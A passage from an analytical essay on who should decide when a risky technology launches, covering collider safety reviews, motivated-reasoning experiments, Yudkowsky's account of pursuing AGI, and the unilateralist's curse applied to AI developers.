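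Both groups concluded that RHIC was safe. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to survive long enough, a collision would have to produce a lump, and that lump would need a negative charge. They thought each condition unlikely. They also cited the Moon's survival as evidence. Over about five billion years, cosmic rays have caused some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei there, at the energies of older accelerators.

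The first version of their report said that, even on fairly pessimistic assumptions, this evidence left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent calculated this margin. On those assumptions, if a disaster at RHIC were certain, cosmic rays should already have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so the Moon's survival rules that out. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. The evidence was therefore compatible with a one-in-10,000 risk of destroying the Earth. By comparison, Johnson notes that US regulators may act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

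The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But it had only calculated that the risk of destroying the Earth was at most one in 500 million per year. If the risk were that high, running RHIC for that long would probably destroy the Earth.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk could be zero. But the CERN group's limit for RHIC's planned ten years, multiplied by six billion people, comes to 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks nobody would have allowed the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argues that the risk should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to match established policy on radiation hazards.

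The Brookhaven panel revised its report in response. It tightened the limit tenfold, removed the word "comfortable" and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. It also wrote that the evidence from the Moon was not central, because basic physics ruled out the danger. It added that no limit is possible if critics can assume arbitrarily bad physics. Kent accepts that this position may be defensible, but the laboratory had publicised a different argument. As far as he knows, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation based on the revised report.

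Nobody can show that the physicists' interest in the machine caused these mistakes. The mistakes all made RHIC look safer, as one would expect from people who wanted it to run, but there are too few to establish a pattern. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* suggests a more innocent explanation, which is that physicists routinely dismiss ideas with a 1% chance of being right because research would otherwise slow down. But a 1% chance of error is alarming when the error could mean the end of the world. People with interests of their own also did some of the checking. Each group found a loophole in the other's argument, and Kent had financial support from CERN while he wrote his critique.

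### The collider at CERN

CERN faced a new version of the black-hole question before it started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Brookhaven's panel had relied on gravity being far too weak to matter in such collisions. In 2001, however, the physicist Steven Giddings suggested that, if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the safety argument changed. CERN commissioned a panel that it presented as independent, although one of the six members worked there. In 2003 the panel answered that any black holes would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. The following year William Unruh, whose own work had supported Hawking's prediction, wrote with a colleague that it remained an open question whether real black holes evaporate. (Unruh later said that physics would have to be very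 weird for them not to.)

CERN then set up another group, and according to Johnson, all five members came from CERN's own theory division. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) kept the argument from evaporation and added evidence from stars. Cosmic rays strike white dwarfs and neutron stars at higher energies than the LHC can reach. These stars are dense enough to stop a black hole that would fly through the Earth, so if such black holes were stable and dangerous, they should have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the group, worked out the details with Giddings. CERN had granted Giddings a visiting post in 2006, which he held in 2009, but their paper lists only his Californian university as his affiliation.

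The changes improved the argument, because the evidence from the stars does not depend on whether black holes evaporate. Still, keeping the same conclusion while changing the arguments for it can look like advocacy.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the LHC as a test case for a general problem with tiny risks. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

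P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues think even this may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten of every thousand papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another check found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

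*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano told a conference in Oxford about probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument behind such a figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, it hardly matters whether the calculation gives 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. For the full probability to be below 10⁻¹⁵, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed would have to be less than 10⁻¹². A second, independent argument helps because both would have to be wrong, and CERN's evidence from the stars is valuable mainly because it provides one.

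Jaffe and colleagues reasonably reply that the assumptions needed to undermine the evidence from the Moon would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. They think P(X | not A) in the formula is also minuscule, because a mistake in one proof of safety leaves the rest of physics intact. They may well be right, and both colliders went on to run for years without harm. But nobody can calculate that probability the way physicists calculated the number of collisions on the Moon. It depends on expert judgement, which is the part of a safety case that a conflict of interest can most easily distort and that outsiders find hardest to check.

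### "Only insiders know enough"

Outsiders make mistakes too. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, calculated that black holes from the LHC might end the world slightly more than five years after the collider reached full energy. It has run at close to full energy since 2015, and no such disaster has occurred.

Arthur Compton relied on this objection in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. As Johnson recounts, Compton knew that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster, but he did not tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins. Hutchins was a lawyer, and Compton thought it wrong to ask him to judge nuclear physics. Compton later explained that Hutchins could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong."

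The reactor ran safely, but Compton had judged how likely the reaction was to run away and also decided that the university and its neighbours should accept that chance. Physicists were the right people to estimate the chance, but whether to accept it was not a question of physics, and Compton wanted the reactor built. Similarly, the law bars a judge who part-owns a company from hearing its lawsuits, however well the judge understands the business.

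People without a stake in an experiment can also have the knowledge needed to judge its risks. Kent is a theoretical physicist, but the worst errors in the RHIC reports concerned what a limit on a probability means, so he could have found them without knowing anything about strange quarks. Insiders may keep their doubts to themselves. Samuel Goudsmit, who ran Brookhaven's physics department in the 1950s, wrote that he would deny use of its accelerator to anyone whose temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist. A researcher who needed the machine would hesitate to question its safety.

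Insiders may also disagree, so anyone who wants to leave the decision to them still has to choose which insiders. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster seals, argued for hours against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Price recalls that NASA's management described its target for catastrophic failure as one in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual risk at about one in 100.

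In a new field, nearly everyone with the necessary knowledge may work for a developer. In a similar situation in medicine, the National Academies accept that a hospital may let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial, because the inventor may be needed to make sure that patients receive the product safely. They treat this as an exception that requires safeguards. The inventor's expertise is a good reason to let the inventor advise on the trial, but not to let the inventor decide alone whether it should begin.

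## Motivated reasoning and how an advocate could detect it

An advocate can understate a danger without lying. People who want a conclusion to be true tend to weigh the evidence in its favor, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. An advocate who does this will sincerely report that the technology is ready.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting a particular answer. People who want to be accurate use the memories and rules of reasoning that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use those most likely to produce it. For example, students who hope to do well may remember more of their successes than their failures and invent theories about why their personalities suit academic work.

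People cannot believe whatever they like, though. Kunda thinks they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and drop the conclusion if they can't. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion on another occasion. The bias can therefore affect their beliefs most when the evidence is mixed. An advocate would struggle to believe that a rocket is safe the day after it explodes, but may find good reasons to believe that a system is safe if it passed nine tests out of ten.

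Psychologists in the 1970s objected that prior beliefs, rather than motives, could explain the results of experiments on motivated reasoning. For example, an engineer who has watched a design succeed for years has grounds to expect more success, and would expect it even with nothing to gain. One way to isolate the effect of having a side is to assign sides at random.

### The motorcycle accident

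Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe experiments that did this with a lawsuit. Pairs of students played a motorcyclist claiming $100,000 and the driver he was suing. Both read the same 27 pages of case materials and knew the other had too. A judge had also read the materials and set an award of $30,560, which the students did not know. Each student guessed the award, with a reward for a close guess, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had 30 minutes to bargain, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied.

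Students playing the motorcyclist guessed almost twice as much, on average, as those playing the driver. Pairs with very different guesses were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had found a similar pattern in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, where costly strikes in a bargaining game lasted longer when the two sides had more biased ideas of a fair outcome. But stubbornness might explain both the extreme guesses and the refusal to compromise.

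To rule this out, the three researchers ran an experiment with Colin Camerer, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), that varied when students learned their roles. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Some students learned their role, read the file, made their guesses and then bargained. Others read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their role just before bargaining. Both groups had the same facts and the same incentives to settle, but the students who knew their side while reading reached fewer settlements. The researchers expected this because they thought people would find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made.

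*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis found that there was probably no effect. They still count the replication as a success, which seems generous. They also found that the students' biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlements.

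Some evidence also comes from real disputes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania what they considered a fair comparison for teachers' pay. Biased answers were associated with failed negotiations. An advocate has similar freedom in choosing which earlier technology to compare a new one with.

In the 1997 experiment, researchers tried to remove the bias. After 98 business students had learned their roles and read the file, the researchers told about half of them in writing that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list the weaknesses in theirs.

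| | No note | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These differences are large, but they come from only 49 pairs. In the researchers' earlier work, telling students about the bias had no effect. The students expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

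### Separating motives from prior beliefs

Most advocates start with an opinion. This makes motivated reasoning hard to detect, because someone with good reason to think a technology is safe should be somewhat suspicious of a report that it is dangerous.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way around this problem. Participants answered factual questions, for example about crime, with a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower. The message came either from a source that was always right or from one that was always wrong, and the participant had to judge which. Since participants thought both answers equally likely, the message told them nothing about the source. In Thaler's model, though, a motivated reasoner judges the source by

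logit P(right | message) = logit P(right) + log [P(message | right) / P(message | wrong)] + φM

where logit p means log(p/(1 − p)), M measures how much more welcome the message would be if it were true, and φ measures how easily the person's wishes sway them. The middle term is zero in this experiment. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, φ is zero too, so the message changes nothing.

About 1,000 Americans took part. On average, they thought messages favouring their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the reliable source than messages against it. The effect appeared clearly on eight of nine political topics and again in a preregistered replication a year later. On these topics, people trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true ones that corrected them.

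A small bias of this kind could add up. Someone who starts at 50% and rates welcome messages at 54.5% and unwelcome ones at 45.5% is treating each welcome message as if it were real evidence with odds of 1.2 to 1. An advocate who did the same with eight uninformative but welcome safety reports would lower their estimate of a risk from 50% to 19%. In the worked example on timing, a decider who made almost exactly this mistake launched 9.2 years too early. However, nobody has shown that the bias accumulates this regularly, and Thaler's messages were about politics rather than engineering.

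Other experiments have found less evidence of motivated reasoning. Thaler cites three in which people learned more from good news than from bad, and five that found no such effect. Some researchers think that ordinary slowness to change one's mind, or lazy thinking, matters far more than motive. *The psychology of fake news*, a review of why people believe false stories, attributes their errors mainly to a lack of careful reasoning and relevant knowledge. If advocates err for the same reasons, checking more thoroughly would help them more than worrying about their motives.

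### Sincerity, training and talent

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can put a role aside. In one experiment, participants acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company, for a $9 fee that did not depend on the price. Afterwards they gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million on average, and buyers' agents at $11.3 million.

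The agents apparently believed these numbers. They admitted to some bias, but less than half of the actual amount, and 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' when only 25% were. In another of the experiments, paying agents according to the price did not detectably increase the bias in their private valuations. Having a side was enough to bias them, so an unpaid enthusiast with nothing to disclose might be as biased as a shareholder.

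Professional training offers limited protection against bias. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 391 students at two leading American law schools to argue one side of a Supreme Court case or to act as judges. Most had their roles for 40 minutes or less. Half of those who argued the government's side then predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of their opponents and 40% of the judges. A reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because such biases persist after people give up the role, when they no longer have a motive. But he adds that the cause hardly matters in practice, because the lawyer's prediction is wrong either way.

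*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 competitive debaters, who learned which side they had to argue only 15 minutes before speaking. Before the debate began, they already thought that facts favourable to their side were more likely to be true and that its case was stronger. The effect was about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, but it persisted when the prize for accuracy was ten times larger. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts but no less overconfident in their side. Debaters who believed in the side they drew scored higher. Founders who have to persuade investors may gain from sincere overconfidence in the same way.

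Experience may even make motivated reasoning worse. Subjects in *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) were over-optimistic only when they had extensive experience of their assigned role.

None of these studies measured intelligence. If Kunda is right that people believe what they can justify, a more intelligent person may be able to justify more beliefs. Intelligence probably helps more against carelessness than against wishful thinking.

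### "I'm not ready"

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in the 1990s to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and later became known for warning about it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes realising in late 2002 that his 1997 proposals could have destroyed the world if they had worked at all. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of making AI safe, but he had not stopped trying to build AGI.

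For Yudkowsky, stopping meant saying "I'm not ready", which he calls terribly difficult in his field. AGI researchers respected people who had written code or who needed only money to start, and anyone who admitted to not knowing how to build AGI lost status. Yudkowsky thinks this attitude, which he shared, did more to keep him from stopping than his reluctance to delay a future he considered right and necessary.

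He had careful arguments for continuing at full speed and for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake. He also used to say that if he paused for safety, less careful projects would win. He came to believe that he had never really felt he could fail, and he suspects that other researchers imagine losing to a rival far more vividly than killing everyone. His case fits Kunda's theory well, because each argument was respectable enough to satisfy him. The argument about rivals may even be correct. One reader replied that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first AGI, so a project that tackled safety first was unlikely to win. Another answered that there is no point in building AGI faster unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

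This is one man's memory of events six years earlier, and by 2008 his reputation depended on the cautious view. He also had no working system and no investors expecting a return, so stopping was easier for him than it would be for most companies today.

### Tests an advocate can run

Yudkowsky changed his mind after a sudden insight, but nobody can plan to have one. The following tests are more practical, though the evidence for them is uneven.

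Before the safety results arrive, an advocate can write down which results would make her delay the launch, and for how long. If she cannot think of any, the safety tests are not informing her decision. The evidence for this method is indirect, because the relevant experiments did not test a written list of conditions. In experiments Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their judgements showed less bias, but only if they knew this before seeing the information. The accident experiment also suggests that forming a view before having a side helps. A written list would not bind the advocate if she could quietly revise it.

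Once the results are in, an advocate can ask whether the same evidence would have persuaded her if it had pointed the other way. In the rehearsal before the Trinity test, nearly all of the radioactive material rose into the sky, which reassured the man responsible for radiation safety. He could have asked himself whether, if most of it had fallen on the ground, he would have recommended against the test or argued that the real bomb would be two hundred times as powerful and might behave differently. That difference in size was an equally good reason to doubt the reassuring result.

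This test has the best evidence behind it. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people stopped reading evidence in a biased way when told to "consider the opposite". Kunda notes that in the same experiment, telling people to be accurate did not remove the bias. The results from listing weaknesses also support the method, though some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Spamann mentions another promising technique, in which people estimate each part of a probability calculation separately and then see the combined result. An advocate could do this with the chances that a system has a fault, that testers miss it and that it then causes a disaster.

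She can also compare a written record of her past forecasts with what happened. This can reveal errors that introspection misses, since the agents who bet so badly on their own valuations could not tell when they were accurate. Suppose she made 20 independent forecasts and was 90% sure of each. If her confidence was justified, she should expect to be wrong about twice, and would be wrong five times or more only about 4% of the time. But records may not persuade people who explain away their failures. Babcock and colleagues suspect that litigants who kept losing would blame unfair judges for a long time before blaming themselves. Forecasts about schedules and test results are also only a rough guide to someone's judgement about a catastrophe that has never happened.

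Finally, she can ask an opponent to restate the case for launching, including its weak points, and see whether she accepts the new version. An opponent is less likely than she is to list only harmless weaknesses. However, listening to the other side may achieve little. After an hour of debate, Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters could name more arguments for the other side but were about as biased as before. It would probably help more if she then wrote out the opponent's objections herself, as the students did with the weaknesses in their cases.

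Moore and colleagues point out that people tend to shift their judgements towards the known preferences of whoever will hold them to account. Having to defend a launch date to a board that wants an early launch could therefore make the advocate more biased.

### Cautious people have motives too

Motives seem to be as good a reason to distrust advocates' critics as to distrust advocates. Regulators may fear blame for a disaster more than blame for a delay that few people notice. Someone who has warned the public for ten years may be embarrassed if the launch goes well. People can also gain status by being cautious, and one reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who never build anything can never be shown to have failed.

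This objection is correct about the psychology. In the valuation experiment, sellers' agents overestimated the value by about $2.4 million and buyers' agents underestimated it by about $2.6 million, so wanting a low number distorted judgement about as much as wanting a high one. A cautious adviser should therefore take the same tests as an advocate, and say in advance which results would persuade her to accept a launch. If no result would, her objection is not evidence about this launch, because she would have objected whether or not the technology was safe.

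Opposing biases do not reliably cancel out. The average of the two groups' valuations was $13.9 million, almost exactly the experts' figure, but this was because the experts' figure happened to lie near the middle. As Spamann points out, when two sides disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which. Both may be wrong in the same direction. A compromise between an advocate and a critic is no more reliable than the positions they start from, and a party that expects a compromise has a reason to exaggerate.

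Advocates and cautious advisers usually differ in power. An adviser who exaggerates a danger gives the launch authority another argument to check, whereas an advocate who is also the launch authority can act on her own mistake. Their mistakes may also differ in how much harm they do. Underestimating the risk was much worse than overestimating it in the main timing example, though not where safety research achieved little. The case for worrying more about advocates depends on these differences, not on cautious people being more honest.

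### Motivated people can be right

A calculation is no less valid because its author hoped for the answer, and anyone with the data and the skill can check it. The physicists who showed that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere worked for the people building it, and they were right. Almost everyone who understands a technology has some motive, so accusations of bias are easy to make and can become an excuse for not answering an argument.

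Motives matter when listeners have to rely on someone's word. Suppose that half of all proposed launches are dangerous. A neutral expert approves 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones, while an advocate approves 98% and 60%. The expert's approval lowers the chance of danger from 50% to 18%, but the advocate's lowers it only to 38%. If the advocate says the launch should wait, the chance of danger rises to 95%, compared with 89% when the neutral expert says so. An advocate who argues for delay therefore deserves particular attention, as does a habitually cautious adviser who says it is time to launch.

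Outsiders have a good reason to discount the advocate's opinion on the parts of a safety case they cannot check, even if that opinion is correct.

### What follows for the choice of decider

An advocate should test her own reasoning whoever makes the decision, because she will probably judge better if she does. But she cannot easily prove to anyone else that she ran the tests honestly, and neither her sincerity nor her talent is much of a guarantee that she did. This is a reason to use her knowledge without giving her the final say.

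People can become biased just by working for one side, so removing a decider's financial interests is not enough to make them neutral. A better decider would examine the evidence before having any stake in the answer, and would not report to people who want a particular launch date. Putting a committed critic in charge would replace one bias with another, which is an improvement only if a wrong launch would do more harm than a wrong delay.

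## Why the most optimistic party tends to decide

A launch can come too early even if everyone who could order it is selfless and unbiased. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and "a touch of home", and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. Anyone else's decision against importing rabbits would have made no difference, because one person importing them was enough to cause the damage.

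When any one of several parties can act alone, the party with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

### One yes is enough

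Suppose N parties could each launch a technology, and the launch has a true value V to the world, whoever carries it out. Nobody knows V. Each party's estimate is V plus an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each party launches if its estimate is above zero.

Let V be −1, so that the launch would do harm. A party gets this wrong if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The technology stays unlaunched only if all N parties avoid the mistake, so the chance of a wrong launch is

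P = 1 − 0.84ᴺ

That comes to 29% for two parties, 50% for four and 82% for ten. The parties are all equally careful, but each added party is another chance for somebody to be too optimistic. Mistakes in the other direction hardly matter. If V were +1, four parties would miss the launch only if all of them badly underestimated V, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The number of parties is also growing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) names four young companies, in addition to the large developers, pursuing AI that designs its own successors. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of about 350 experts,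 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035.

### What it means that nobody else would go ahead

A party that understands the curse can correct for it without consulting anyone. Its choice matters only if all the others hold back, since otherwise the launch happens anyway. It should therefore estimate the launch's value on the assumption that nobody else would go ahead. The others' reluctance is evidence that the launch is worth less than it seems.

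Bostrom and colleagues work this out for launches whose true values are spread around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A lone decider whose estimate is 1 should expect a true value of about 0.5, halfway between the estimate and the average launch, and should go ahead. But if there are three other parties and all their estimates are below 1, the expected value is about zero, so 1 is the lowest estimate on which any of the four should act. With two parties, the threshold is 0.54.

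If all four parties use the higher threshold, a launch worth −1 goes ahead 9% of the time instead of 50%, and a launch worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But each party has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to use the same threshold. Also, the value of a real technology is rarely a single number that anyone could compare with 0.54.

### Deliberating and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer launches too often. They describe three ways to do this.

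In collective deliberation, the parties share their data and arguments in the hope of agreeing. This works well when it is possible, but the parties may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. If scientists accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, they could not safely ask the world whether to publish. People may also still disagree after talking. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which AI should be allowed to start improving itself. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were imagining fundamentally different futures, and that more data about today's systems might not have changed this.

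With epistemic deference, each party changes its belief because others disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. His proof doesn't directly apply to real people, who start from different assumptions and are not ideally rational. The higher threshold is a version of epistemic deference that needs no communication.

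With moral deference, a party keeps its opinion but does not act on it, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because the choice would no longer fall to the most optimistic. More sensible rules are to obey existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote or, if a vote is impossible, to imagine how it would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

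Laws help less if each country makes its own. The country most optimistic about a launch is the most likely to permit it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to countries too.

The table applies the model to four parties under different rules.

| Rule | A launch worth −1 goes ahead | A launch worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one yes is enough | 50% | 99.9% |
| Any one yes, on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |
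| One party, chosen at random, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Three of the four must agree | 1% | 88% |
| The four act on their average estimate | 2% | 98% |
| All four must agree | 0.1% | 50% |

Averaging the parties' estimates works best overall, but only if they report them honestly. A party that wants the launch could report 10 instead of 1 and raise the average enough to get it approved. Exaggerating doesn't help in a vote, because a strong opinion counts the same as a mild one.

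### When one no is enough

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse. If any party can block a launch, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and half of the good launches don't happen. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse mythology: the dead god Baldr could return if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its resolutions in the same way.

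Each added veto blocks good launches as well as bad ones, which is a reason to be sparing with vetoes. Suppose that good and bad launches are equally common, and that each party independently judges either kind correctly 84% of the time. If a second party gets a veto over a single decider, the share of bad launches that go ahead falls from 16% to 2.5%, and the share of good ones from 84% to 71%. Both fall by about 13 points, so this veto is worthwhile if a wrong launch is at all worse than a wrong delay. A second veto is worthwhile only if a wrong launch is more than five times as bad as a wrong delay, and a third only if it is 28 times as bad. A wrong launch could well be that much worse for a technology that might kill millions. For most products, one independent veto provides most of the protection.

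Veto holders can also correct for the curse by considering what they should infer if everyone else would go ahead. If four of them each block a launch only when their own estimate of its value is below −1, a launch worth +1 goes ahead 91% of the time and one worth −1 goes ahead 6% of the time.

According to the model, the four men who could each call off the Trinity test would often have stopped a test worth carrying out if they had judged independently. Their agreement is another reason, though a weak one, to doubt that each was free to say no.

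A mistaken veto is often easier to correct than a mistaken launch, because the developer can ask again once it has better evidence. But a veto protects people much less if the developer can ask again without better evidence, or try one regulator after another, because it then needs only one mistaken approval to launch.

### Who becomes a developer

The parties able to launch the technology are those that chose to build it, and most people who thought it was a bad idea did something else. These parties are therefore not a random selection of competent judges, as assumed so far.

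Suppose that 1,000 equally able and honest people consider building a technology whose true value is −1. About 160 conclude that it is worthwhile, and only they go ahead. Their average estimate is about +0.5, which is about 1.5 too high. If these 160 later vote on whether to launch and have learned nothing new, they will all vote yes, although 84% of the original 1,000 would have voted no. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem with their own proposal for a majority vote, which would be skewed if it left out people who lack the means to launch only because they decided long ago not to develop them.

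Surveys offer some support for this account. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and compared their answers with a survey of the British public. About 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Tech Brew (2025) breaks the 87% down into 54% who saw more benefits and 33% who saw a rough balance. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much.

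Fewer than one in ten invited researchers replied, and most who did worked at universities. The survey also cannot show whether optimists enter the field or the work makes people optimistic. Researchers may also be optimistic because they know more about what AI can do.

Other evidence suggests that experts do not always play down the dangers. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a panel questioned in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey in which 41% of AI scientists, but only 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits. People who build AI seem to expect both more harm and more good from it than the public does, but the main difference is in how much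 good they expect, which is enough for selection to favour an early launch.

People on the cautious side are self-selected too, just as the founders of AI companies are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey had put it at 5%.

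### Staff who fear what they are building

Many people at AI companies take the dangers seriously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that all the interviewees from leading companies had thought about AI speeding up its own development, and that their employers encouraged them to discuss it, while academics had often given it little thought. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The petition does not show how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

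When Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote in a post quoted by TechSpot that people there understood the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If he is right, the company attracts people who think it is safer than its rivals, rather than people who think the technology is safe.

The basic model assumes that a launch has the same value whoever carries it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* drops that assumption and finds that the parties who most fear a disaster, and most distrust their rivals' precautions, have the strongest incentive to go first. The important error is then overestimating one's own carefulness. Several companies can each believe they are the most careful, though at most one can be right.

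Resignations may strengthen this selection for optimism. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that some experts at leading AI companies were quitting in protest. Those who quit this way warn the public, but they also leave a slightly more optimistic staff to make the next decision.

### Lone actors who were right

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding or promotion, so a principle of conformity would only slow progress further. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually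 Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people may already conform enough to cancel out the curse.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of their paper, calls it embarrassing that the principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful lone actors better than failed ones. They also think excessive deference may once have balanced the curse but has weakened in science, where prizes now go to people who are original and first. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky, since a long run of wins is less impressive if the individual gambles were all parts of one large bet on science.

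The essay's examples are also mixed. Petrov's decision helped prevent a launch, so it is a better argument for vetoes than for acting alone. One reader pointed out that Galileo's opponents did not share his idea of the common good, and that many of the officials who kept quiet about the Vietnam War documents Daniel Ellsberg leaked were involved in what the documents exposed. The model describes honest people who disagree about what is best, and offers little guidance on defying people who want something else.

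Another reader argued that somebody else would soon have invented the machine gun if its inventor had not, whereas some new technologies could end human history. A third replied that every age has thought itself exceptional. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't address the difference between holding an opinion and launching a technology. Other scientists can refute a mistaken theory, but nobody could recall the rabbits once they had been released. The essay is persuasive about the freedom to disagree, but much less persuasive about irreversible launches. A commenter's slogan, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", seems about right.

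### Errors that everyone shares

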